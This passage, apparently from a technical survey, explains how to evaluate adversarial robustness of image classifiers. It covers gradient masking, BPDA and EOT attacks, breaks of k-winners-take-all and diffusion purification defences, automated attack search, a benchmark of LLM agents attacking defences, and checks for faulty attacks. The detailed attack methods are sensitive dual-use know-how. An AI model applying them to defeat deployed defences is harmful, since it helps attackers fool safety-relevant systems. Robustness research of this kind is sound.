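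If even one full run takes too much compute, Square Attack can run on a random sample of the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. If it would break 1% of those images, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that it would break.

The code prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since the resulting figure may still be too high. Croce and colleagues added this message because of the k-winners-take-all model from the 2020 evaluation. The standard version of AutoAttack left that model with 18.50% robust accuracy, and running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%.

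## When gradients mislead the attack

The k-winners-take-all model has many adversarial examples that its gradients don't lead to, so its accuracy keeps falling as gradient-free searches run longer. This kind of gradient masking can make PGD and APGD fail on a model that is as easy to fool as an undefended one.

Very large logits, as in the Atzmon network, are one cause of misleading gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three others that follow from a defence's design, namely missing or incorrect gradients, randomness, and computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially under the threat models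 the developers had chosen.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Missing or incorrect | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Missing or incorrect | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Missing or incorrect | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
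| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |

The third row is a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its developers had not proposed it as a defence. The two defences without masking both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower their accuracy below the reported figures.

Adversarial training doesn't rule out masking, however. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES can mask gradients at some batch sizes, learning rates and loss weightings.

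### Components without a usable derivative

Many defences process the image with a function g before passing it to a classifier f. Suppose g rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.25, so 0.60 and all values close to it become 0.50. A tiny change to the image then doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point.

The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces g with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If g changes images only slightly, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

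$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_u f(u)\,\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In the rounding example, the attack computes the classifier's gradient at 0.50 and applies it to the original value of 0.60. If the gradient is positive, four steps of 2/255 raise the value to 0.631, which rounds to 0.75. The classifier's input changes by 0.25, about eight times the budget of 8/255, so the defence has amplified the perturbation.

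These gradients are inexact, so the attack often needs more iterations. The forward pass must still use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on the forward pass too, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

The remedy greatly lowered the reported accuracy of thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding's developers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and 80% with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 30% by using a stand-in that replaces each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 47% without the encoding. The encoding therefore made adversarial training less effective, because its developers had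 trained the network against a weak attack.

The best stand-in depends on the defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) compared the identity function with small networks trained to imitate the defence. Against a thermometer-encoded model, 50 iterations of APGD-CE left 18.5% accuracy with the identity function and 3.7% with a two-layer network. Against a model that compresses images with JPEG, the identity function worked better, leaving 9.6% accuracy compared with 14.9%.

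Sometimes the attacker can delete the component that makes the gradients misleading. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that took the exponential of a value and then its logarithm. These operations cancel mathematically, but in floating-point arithmetic they made the gradients unstable, and removing them broke the defence.

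### Randomness

A randomised defence changes the image or the network in a new way each time it runs. In the usual threat model, the attacker knows the distribution of these changes but not which one the model will draw at test time. A gradient from one draw may be a poor guide to the next, so the attack averages the gradients from n independent draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x),y\big)$$

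Here r is the random draw. The method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). For example, suppose the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the correct sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 67%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of the network, with a probability that depends on their activations. Its developers had tested it only against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step, fixed a numerical problem that made the gradients explode, and reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

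The developers of random resizing and padding considered an attack over many random patterns but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Their strongest attack, which used a fixed set of patterns, left the model with 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced this to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten runs.

Croce and Hein included randomised defences in their 2020 evaluation of AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. These are the results at 8/255, apart from ME-Net with adversarial training, described earlier:

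| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy ensemble (Bao Wang et al.) | 51.48% | 45.56% |
| ME-Net without adversarial training | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| JEM-0 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| JEM-1 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| JEM-10 | 47.6% | 9.92% |

Against the first two defences, APGD averaged 20 gradients per step. The JEM models, by Will Grathwohl and colleagues, apply zero, one or ten random refinement steps to an image before classifying it. Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 without averaging, because randomness had little effect on the results, and reused the same adversarial images on JEM-1 and JEM-10. In the reported figures, ten refinement steps appear to add about 28 points of robust accuracy, but under AutoAttack they appear to add less than 4. An attack designed for JEM-10 might reduce the difference further.

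### Long computations

Some defences clean an image by running a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a factor at every step. Over 100 steps, a gradient that shrinks by a fifth each time falls to about two ten-billionths of its original size, and one that grows by a fifth each time becomes about 80 million times larger.

PixelDefend uses a generative model trained on ordinary images to replace each input with a nearby image to which the model assigns a higher probability. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed attacks on the whole system because the gradients would vanish and the computation would take too long. Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems by using BPDA instead of differentiating through the cleaning process, and accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially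 trained network did not make it more robust.

Another remedy is to search only among images that the cleaning process g leaves unchanged. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and g(h(z)) = h(z), and then optimises z, so the gradient no longer has to pass through g.

Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN, which replaces the input with the closest image that a generative model can produce. They found adversarial examples among the images the model could produce. A perfect search for the closest image would have left these examples unchanged, but the defence's actual search was imperfect and altered them enough to spoil the attack. BPDA worked on only 45% of images, so Defense-GAN was the one defence they broke only partially.

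### The k-winners-take-all model

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, deliberately disrupted a network's gradients so that its adversarial examples would be "evasive rather than eliminated". At each layer, the network keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer has two outputs, 0.50 and 0.49, and keeps only the larger. The next layer multiplies the first output by 2 and the second by −3, so the result is 2 × 0.50 = 1.00. The gradient with respect to the second output is zero, yet raising that output by 0.02 to 0.51 makes it the larger one and changes the result to −3 × 0.51 = −1.53.

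In a network with many wide layers, such jumps lie so close together that almost any small perturbation crosses one. Xiao and colleagues argued that the network can still learn because the jumps are much sparser when the weights change than when the image does. They knew of no smooth approximation that would make BPDA work, and expected any approximation's errors to accumulate across layers.

Croce and Hein tested one of these networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. It classified 79.28% of unaltered images correctly.

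| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reported by the developers | 52.4% |
| APGD-CE | 39.99% |
| APGD-T | 32.34% |
| FAB-T | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four attacks | 18.50% |

FAB-T failed on every image because it uses the gradient to calculate the distance to the decision boundary. On this network, the gradient is accurate only until the next jump, so the calculated distance is usually wrong. APGD's steps don't depend on the size of the gradient, so it tries many well-separated points and can hit an adversarial example by luck. When Tramèr and colleagues ran 400 steps of PGD on a similar network, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack also seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

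Square Attack left accuracy about 12 points lower than APGD-T did, even though it has no access to gradients. The gradient-based attacks also broke few images that Square Attack missed. APGD-T broke 4,694 of the 10,000 test images, and Square Attack broke at least 4,500 of those. On the adversarially trained network from Mądry and his co-authors, by contrast, the three gradient-based attacks produced accuracies within half a point of each other, and Square Attack left accuracy about 8 points higher than any of them did.

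When attacks disagree as much as they do on the k-winners-take-all model, even the lowest measured robust accuracy is unlikely to be close to the true value. Additional restarts of Square Attack reduced the lowest figure for this model to 7.40%.

Tramèr and colleagues went further by smoothing out the jumps. They estimated how the loss changed on average around the image, much as the average height of a staircase over a wide enough stretch rises steadily even though each stair is flat. Each estimate used 20,000 random perturbations, so 100 attack steps took about two million evaluations per image. They attacked two ResNet-18 networks with the k-winners-take-all activation at 8/255. Accuracy fell from a reported 13.1% to 0% without adversarial training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% with it. The activation had therefore removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training.

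*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) emphasises that this averaging serves a different purpose from EOT. EOT averages over a model's random draws at one image, while smoothing averages over many images near the current one, so smoothing can help even against a network with no randomness.

Xiao and colleagues tested their defence against a black-box attacker who builds adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network. But two networks with the same architecture can learn quite different internal representations. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. An attack that queried the network directly would have been a much better test.

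### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

BPDA and EOT became standard tools for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. Among the defences that later evaluations examined, their own developers had tested about a third against adaptive attacks in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 defences they selected from recent papers at leading conferences, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. They contacted the developers of every defence beforehand. One group did not respond, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

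The developers' attacks often failed because they reused a method that had worked on an earlier defence. One of the 13, *The Odds Are Odd*, detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and measuring how much the logits change. The paper reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It tested PGD with EOT, but PGD keeps increasing the model's confidence in the wrong class, and the detector can recognise unusually confident predictions.

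Tramèr and colleagues replaced the loss. They picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and used PGD to give the altered image x′ similar logits, by minimising

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

The altered image then looks like an ordinary member of the other class, with ordinary confidence. The attack always fooled the classifier. The simpler version of the detector caught only 17% of the images, and a version with ten sources of noise caught only 10%. Applying EOT to the new loss reduced detection to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects unaltered images. EOT was useful only with a suitable loss.

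Another of the 13 defenses combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector. Using more PGD iterations and more random samples did not improve the attack, but trying random perturbations with many restarts reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 50% after a few thousand attempts. This worked because the model's scores varied so much between runs. It misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed just by submitting the same image repeatedly.

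The successful attacks were simpler than those the developers had tried. Most were ordinary gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. But no single attack would have broken all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### Diffusion purification

The most persistent dispute about gradient masking concerns defences that use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. A purification defence adds some noise to the input, meant to drown out the adversarial perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove it. An ordinary classifier labels the result. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure.

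DiffPure is random and can run the diffusion model dozens of times per image. Storing every intermediate result for backpropagation takes a lot of memory. BPDA with the identity function doesn't help much either. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this approach works fairly well against blurring and JPEG compression because they barely change most images. Diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even clean images, so the identity function approximates them poorly.

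*DiffAttack* (2023) found that adding a moderate amount of noise gave the highest robust accuracy. It also found that adding little noise makes the gradients easier to compute, while adding a lot damages the image and lowers accuracy even without an attack.

The DiffPure paper argues that its defence does not depend on gradient masking, because Square Attack left higher accuracy than AutoAttack did. This comparison is weak evidence when a defence is randomised, because random variation obscures which of Square Attack's changes help. On the noisy ensemble in Croce and Hein's evaluation, Square Attack left 78.61% accuracy and APGD-CE left 48.81%, even though both averaged over 20 draws. Randomness can therefore make both attacks overestimate robustness, Square Attack more than APGD-CE.

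Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether attacks developed for adversarially trained networks are the strongest against purification. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purifier, argues that existing adaptive tests of DiffPure are insufficient. It recommends PGD with the full gradient, many iterations and many random draws per step. The attack saves memory by recomputing intermediate results as needed instead of storing them all.

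Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured the effect of averaging on four purifiers for CIFAR-10, using 20 steps of PGD:

| Purifier | No attack | One gradient per step | Ten gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.26% | 69.04% | 55.96% |
| GDMP | 91.80% | 53.13% | 40.97% |
| DiffPure with DDPM sampling | 85.94% | 60.25% | 47.27% |
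| DiffPure with DDIM sampling | 88.38% | 54.59% | 42.19% |

Averaging ten gradients lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points on every purifier. The table doesn't show whether accuracy would fall further with more draws or steps.

Liu and colleagues then gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use, making the defence deterministic for the attacker. The purifier with DDIM sampling uses random numbers only when it adds noise, and it lost nearly all its robustness when the attacker knew them. The purifier with DDPM sampling also uses random numbers when it removes noise. It kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the numbers for adding noise, but lost most of it when the attacker also knew the numbers for removing noise.

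If the added noise neutralized adversarial perturbations, knowing the random numbers should matter less. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers mainly prevent the attack from finding the best direction. The purifiers' loss rises steeply in that direction, whereas an adversarially trained network's loss stays fairly flat in every direction. An attacker could know the random numbers if the system's random seed leaked, but the usual threat model assumes that they stay secret. The experiment therefore explains the source of the measured robustness but does not lower the official figure.

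Liu and colleagues propose keeping purification but training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations as well as ordinary noise, so that it learns to remove these perturbations. They report that this consistently improves robustness.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that the apparent robustness of diffusion purification comes from inaccurate gradients and from tests that run the purifier only once on each adversarial image. An attacker may be able to submit the same image again and get a different random draw. They argue that the defense's robustness collapses once an evaluation allows for repeated submissions.

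The result of an evaluation can depend on how it treats repeated random draws. Suppose a model misclassifies an altered image on half of its draws. A single test counts the image as broken half of the time. A test that requires ten errors in ten runs almost always counts it as robust, while one that requires a single error in ten runs counts it as broken 99.9% of the time. Each result is valid for a different attacker. The single test applies to an attacker with one attempt, and the test that requires one error in ten runs applies to an attacker who can keep trying.

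Averaging gradients over random draws can itself mislead an attack on a purifier. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that different draws can require different perturbations. If half of the draws require raising a pixel value and half require lowering it, the average gradient is close to zero, even though moving in either direction would fool the model on half of the draws. Their attack concentrates on the draws that are easiest to exploit, which suits an attacker who can resubmit an image and needs only one success.

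Defenders have responded by building stronger purifiers. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack from DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%. TARO's own purifier and another recent one, AAOpt, were substantially more robust to the same attack. This attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by a measure of visual similarity instead of an ℓp norm. The 0.0% is therefore not comparable with the figures in the table above, which come from ℓ∞ attacks.

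TARO's purifier also resisted adversarial images that the attack built against DiffPure. This adds little evidence, because attacks built against a different model are often weak. Given how other purifiers fared, only an attack designed for TARO's purifier would show how much of its advantage is real.

### Searching for adaptive attacks automatically

Designing an adaptive attack takes expert time, so Yao and colleagues built Adaptive AutoAttack to automate part of the work. It first looks for changes that make the model easier to attack, such as deleting a layer or using BPDA. It then searches through eight attack algorithms, including PGD, APGD and Square Attack, with different losses and settings.

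To save time, the search tests 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter and tests those on twice as many images. It repeats this until one candidate remains. The program then starts again on the images that the chosen attack failed to break. By default, it builds a sequence of three attacks.

Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 defences. They added BPDA to AutoAttack because its gradient-based attacks would otherwise have failed on the non-differentiable models. The program lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack on ten defences and got similar results on the other 14, usually in about half the time.

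The gain depended strongly on the type of defence. On five leading adversarially trained networks, the two programs' results differed by less than 0.1 points. The gains were larger on detectors, randomised models and models with masked gradients. Adding random rotations to one of the five networks appeared to lower its robust accuracy from 60.04% to 49.53% under AutoAttack, but the automated search found attacks that lowered it to 41.99%.

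The two largest gains took extra computation. On an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network at 4/255, AutoAttack left 64.91% accuracy and the standard search left 63.56%. When each attack was allowed up to 30 seconds per image, the search found a sequence that left 17.70%, but running it took 38 hours instead of under two. On a defence that can reject suspicious images, AutoAttack left 77.64% accuracy, and attacks designed for the defence by its own developers left 31.6%. The search left 39.54% with a sequence of three attacks and 26.87% with a sequence of eight.

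These results qualify the conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues but don't overturn it. The program can combine known techniques without an expert, but it can't invent new ones. Hand-built attacks were also still stronger in some cases. Against one detector, the search reduced accuracy to 3.07%, while Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to 0%.

Language models could in principle do the rest of the work, since they can read a paper, study the code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they do this. Each task gives an AI agent the description and code of a defence, and the agent must produce adversarial images that fool the defended model. Grading is simple because a program can run the model on the images and count the errors.

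The benchmark contains 75 defence implementations. A Google self-study course supplied 24 of them, rewriting published defences as clean, simple exercises. The other 51 use real research code. Carlini and his co-authors narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 defences that had public code and differed enough from one another. They could reproduce only 46 papers because of outdated software and missing instructions.

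In the March 2025 results, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises (18 of 24) but only 13% of the defences in real code. A different model did best on real code, breaking 21% of the defences, though it broke only 54% of the exercises. Success on the simplified exercises was therefore a poor predictor of success on the research code that evaluators face.

Other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, but giving the agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate. Some of the benchmark's implementations are simplified or use poor settings, so breaking one doesn't necessarily refute the claims made for the published defence. The scores are for models from early 2025 and don't measure what agents built on late-2026 models can do.

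## Checking whether a failed attack was run properly

When a model keeps high accuracy under attack, it may be robust, its gradients may be misleading, or the evaluator may have made a mistake in the settings or code. Mistakes are often the easiest of the three to find, because they show up in the loss, the gradients and the points the attack tried.

### Six indicators of failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six faults in gradient-based attacks. For each one, it gives a fix and an indicator that a program can compute.

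| Fault | Indicator | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA or remove the cause |
| The gradient is unstable | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at random points very close to the image | Average over the model's randomness or over nearby images |
| The attack discards a success | An earlier point fooled the model, but the returned point doesn't | Return the best point |
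| The attack stops too early | The best loss was still changing over the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The attack uses a stand-in model | The image fools the stand-in but not the full defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no perturbation budget | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks for missing and unstable gradients before the attack, using only ten images. Either fault would make a full run useless, so Pintor and colleagues act on it if it appears on even one image. The next three checks use records from the run. If they show no fault and the attack still fails, the evaluator removes the budget limit and attacks ten images again.

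To test for unstable gradients, the program measures the loss at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 from the image. The average change was 0.06% on an adversarially trained network and 2% on an undefended one. It was 41% on a k-winners-take-all network and 100%, the highest possible value, on a defence that transforms images at random. The 10% threshold leaves a wide margin on both sides. A stable loss can still be useless to the attack. On a defensively distilled network, the loss did not change at all near the image because the softmax probabilities had saturated, and only the checks for a missing gradient and a stuck attack detected the problem.

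### Incomplete optimisation

To judge whether an attack stopped too early, the program tracks the best loss so far, which ignores temporary drops. For an attack that maximises the loss, let M_t be the highest loss up to step t, and let n be the number of steps. The indicator is

$$D = \frac{M_n - M_{n-10}}{M_n - M_0}.$$

D is the share of the total improvement that came in the last ten steps. The optimisation counts as incomplete if D is 1% or more. The table shows selected steps from an invented run.

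| Step | Loss | Best loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 15 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 30 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 40 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

After 20 steps, D = (1.62 − 1.50)/(1.62 − 0.20) = 8.5%, so the attack needs more steps. After 40 steps, D = (1.70 − 1.69)/(1.70 − 0.20) = 0.7%, which is below the threshold.

In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole run, so D is 100% whenever the loss has risen at all, and the indicator always marks the run as too short. A high D is also not a problem on an image where the attack has already succeeded, since the loss can keep rising after the label changes.

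A low value is weaker evidence, because fixed-step PGD often levels off below the maximum when its steps are too large. An attack that never moves also has a perfectly flat loss curve. Pintor and colleagues list D as zero on the distilled network.

### Returning the last point

Pintor and colleagues found a fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. The code returned the last point of the run. In 2024, Cinà and colleagues still described this behaviour as typical of many attack implementations.

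Discarding an adversarial example found during the run matters little when the loss is smooth, because a misclassified image usually stays misclassified as the loss rises. On a jagged loss, the next step can restore the correct label. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, PGD found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images.

Users can avoid the problem without editing the library by wrapping the model in a short program that records every image the attack submits and the label the model predicts for it. The wrapper can then return the best of these images, even if the attack returns a different one.

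AutoAttack has a related problem in transfer tests, because it returns the original image when it fails. This doesn't affect the result for the model under attack. But if an evaluator uses the returned images to test a second model, that model is tested on an unperturbed image wherever the attack failed on the first.

### What the indicators caught

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, then applied the fixes. They also ran APGD with two losses. The table shows robust accuracy.

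| Defence | Original attack | APGD-CE | APGD, DLR loss | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Local-stability detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

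The original evaluation of the ensemble used only ten steps, and 100 steps reduced its accuracy to zero. The original attack on the JPEG defence ignored the compression and used DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary. The compression then undid most of the perturbations. Attacking the full defence with BPDA and pushing for high confidence in the wrong class lowered accuracy to 1%.

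The local-stability detector and deep neural rejection try to recognise adversarial images. Their developers used versions of PGD that multiplied the step size by the raw gradient instead of its sign. If the gradient for a pixel value is 0.0001, 50 steps of size 0.01 move that value by only 0.00005, about a six-hundredth of the 0.031 budget. The two APGD columns also differ greatly on these defences. Deep neural rejection's scores become nearly equal on images unlike the training data, so the denominator of the DLR loss approaches zero and the loss saturates.

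Pintor and colleagues chose most of these evaluations because others had already exposed their faults. The exception was deep neural rejection, which several members of the same team had developed and nobody had broken before. Because of this selection, the experiment shows that the indicators recognise known faults, but not how common such faults are. None of the indicators triggered for PGD on the undefended network or the adversarially trained one, which had 0% and 48% robust accuracy.

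After the fixes, k-winners-take-all still triggered the indicators for early stopping and for getting stuck. The warning was correct, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of similar networks under attack to below 1%.

The check without a budget limit is harder to interpret. It triggered on all six of the more recent robust networks that Pintor and colleagues tested, and they called those evaluations unreliable. For five of the networks, the unlimited attack failed on two to five of the ten images. But they did not go on to lower the networks' robust accuracy. An attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search the region within 8/255 of it well. Triggering this check is therefore a reason to try another loss, but it doesn't prove that the measured accuracy is wrong.

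### AttackBench

Two libraries can give quite different results for the same attack even when neither crashes or discards a success. Cinà and colleagues measured these differences by testing 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and a selection of them on ImageNet. They report over 800 configurations, but their totals for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to 650.

Every implementation ran with mostly default settings and at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 steps of ordinary PGD. The benchmark wraps the model to count the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can't make further progress.

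The benchmark scores attacks by how small their successful perturbations are. PGD and APGD work at a fixed ε, so the benchmark runs them at ten values of ε. In ℓ∞ it starts at 1/255 and doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success, until it has one value that works and one that doesn't, and then narrows the gap between them. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, which leaves about 100 steps for each.

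The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best combination of all the attacks tested:

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here A is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against ε. A* is the same area for the combination, which uses the smallest perturbation any attack found for each image. The model's accuracy without an attack is ρ, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combination fools the model on every image. An attack that matches the combination scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0.

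Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations that fool it have sizes 2 and 6. Then ε₀ = 6, and the area A* is the average size, 4. An attack that finds perturbations of 3 and 6 has an area of 4.5, so its optimality is (6 − 4.5)/(6 − 4) = 75%.

The table gives ℓ∞ scores on CIFAR-10. The averages cover five networks, including the two shown separately. AdvLib and DeepRobust are other attack libraries.

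| Attack and library | Undefended | k-winners-take-all | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, original code | 99.0% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| APGD, AdvLib | 97.9% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| APGD, ART | 93.2% | 76.0% | 77.5% |
| PGD, AdvLib | 96.9% | 81.9% | 93.2% |
| PGD, Foolbox | 95.4% | 76.0% | 91.2% |
| PGD, Torchattacks | 88.6% | 80.9% | 89.4% |
| PGD, DeepRobust | 86.0% | 81.7% | 89.1% |
| PGD, ART | 77.4% | 86.6% | 88.2% |
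| FGSM, Torchattacks | 56.2% | 51.8% | 62.9% |

APGD-T had the highest average, at 97.6%, just ahead of the original APGD code. On the undefended network, PGD's score varied by almost 20 points between libraries, while the best versions of PGD and APGD were only 2 points apart. The choice of library can therefore make a new attack look better or worse when a paper compares it with "PGD".

Some of the differences come from default settings. ART runs APGD with five restarts instead of one, which uses up the passes before the search can reach smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 39.1% and AdvLib's version scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib's used the DLR loss. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the two versions scored similarly on CIFAR-10.

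In the most serious failure, Torchattacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes when the benchmark ran it on batches of images, so it never attacked them. Its 5.2% success rate on the undefended network came entirely from images the network already misclassified. An evaluator who looked only at the result would have reported 94.8% robust accuracy for this network. When the same code processed one image at a time, it worked and had a success rate of 98.5%.

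That case also casts doubt on the lowest scores, because the published table gives the idle attack an optimality of 66% when the formula should give it zero. The scores of attacks that succeed on most images don't have this problem, but they have other limits. The benchmark includes no gradient-free attacks, so on a model with misleading gradients even the best combination may be far from the true optimum. And because the wrapper saves the best point itself, the scores don't show whether a library returns the last point instead.

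### Sanity checks

Evaluators can find many faults without reading any code, by comparing results that should be related in a fixed way. Carlini and colleagues recommend several such comparisons.

Accuracy should never rise as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. It should also eventually reach zero. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every CIFAR-10 image into the same grey square, so accuracy can be no higher than 10%. With no limit, the attacker can submit a picture of another class, so an attack that still leaves accuracy above zero is faulty. However, a weak attack can pass this test. In AttackBench, FGSM fooled the undefended network on 99.8% of images once the budget was large enough, even though it needed much larger perturbations than PGD.

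More steps should make little difference once an attack has converged, so Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, they expect attacks with a step size of 1/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although one evaluation needed a million. They argue that a threat model can't reasonably assume an attacker who can compute 100 steps but not 1,000. Restarts, another step size or another loss can reveal a search that has settled on a poor maximum, which doubling the steps doesn't.

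Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks, because an attacker who knows the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack. The comparison is most useful image by image. A white-box attack that is stronger on average may still miss some images that a gradient-free attack breaks, and those images can help the evaluator find out why it missed them. The check fails when both attacks have trouble, for instance because the model is randomized or rounds its output scores. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label, so rounded scores don't affect it, but it needs many more queries. Carlini and colleagues consider more than 100,000 queries normal for black-box attacks.

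Random search is an even simpler comparison. The recommended test is to try a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images. If this finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed, the attack can be improved. If it finds none, the result shows very little, because the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out.

The evaluator can also run the attack on a version of the model without the defence. If the attack fails there too, the problem is in the attack or in some other part of the model. For a randomised defence, the evaluator can fix the random numbers, check that the attack works, and then gradually restore the randomness. Success on the simplified model shows that the basic code works, but not that the attack can handle the parts the evaluator removed.

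Carlini and colleagues call their full checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass every item. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, doesn't pass them all.

### The checks in a 2026 paper

Gonçalves and colleagues used three of these checks to argue that their module, which rescales a network's internal activations, does not mask gradients. Accuracy under PGD fell as they raised the number of steps from 1 to 200 at a budget of 8/255. It also fell as they raised the budget from 2/255 to 64/255 with 20 steps. Accuracy was higher under Square Attack than under any of APGD-CE, APGD on the DLR loss and FAB.

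The module passed all three checks, yet its 9.5-point advantage under PGD shrank to 3 points under AutoAttack. If PGD is weaker against the network with the module, it overestimates that network's accuracy, but the measured accuracy can still fall with every increase in step count or budget. A steady error in the attack would also produce the steady gap between the two networks' curves that Gonçalves and colleagues took as a sign of real robustness.

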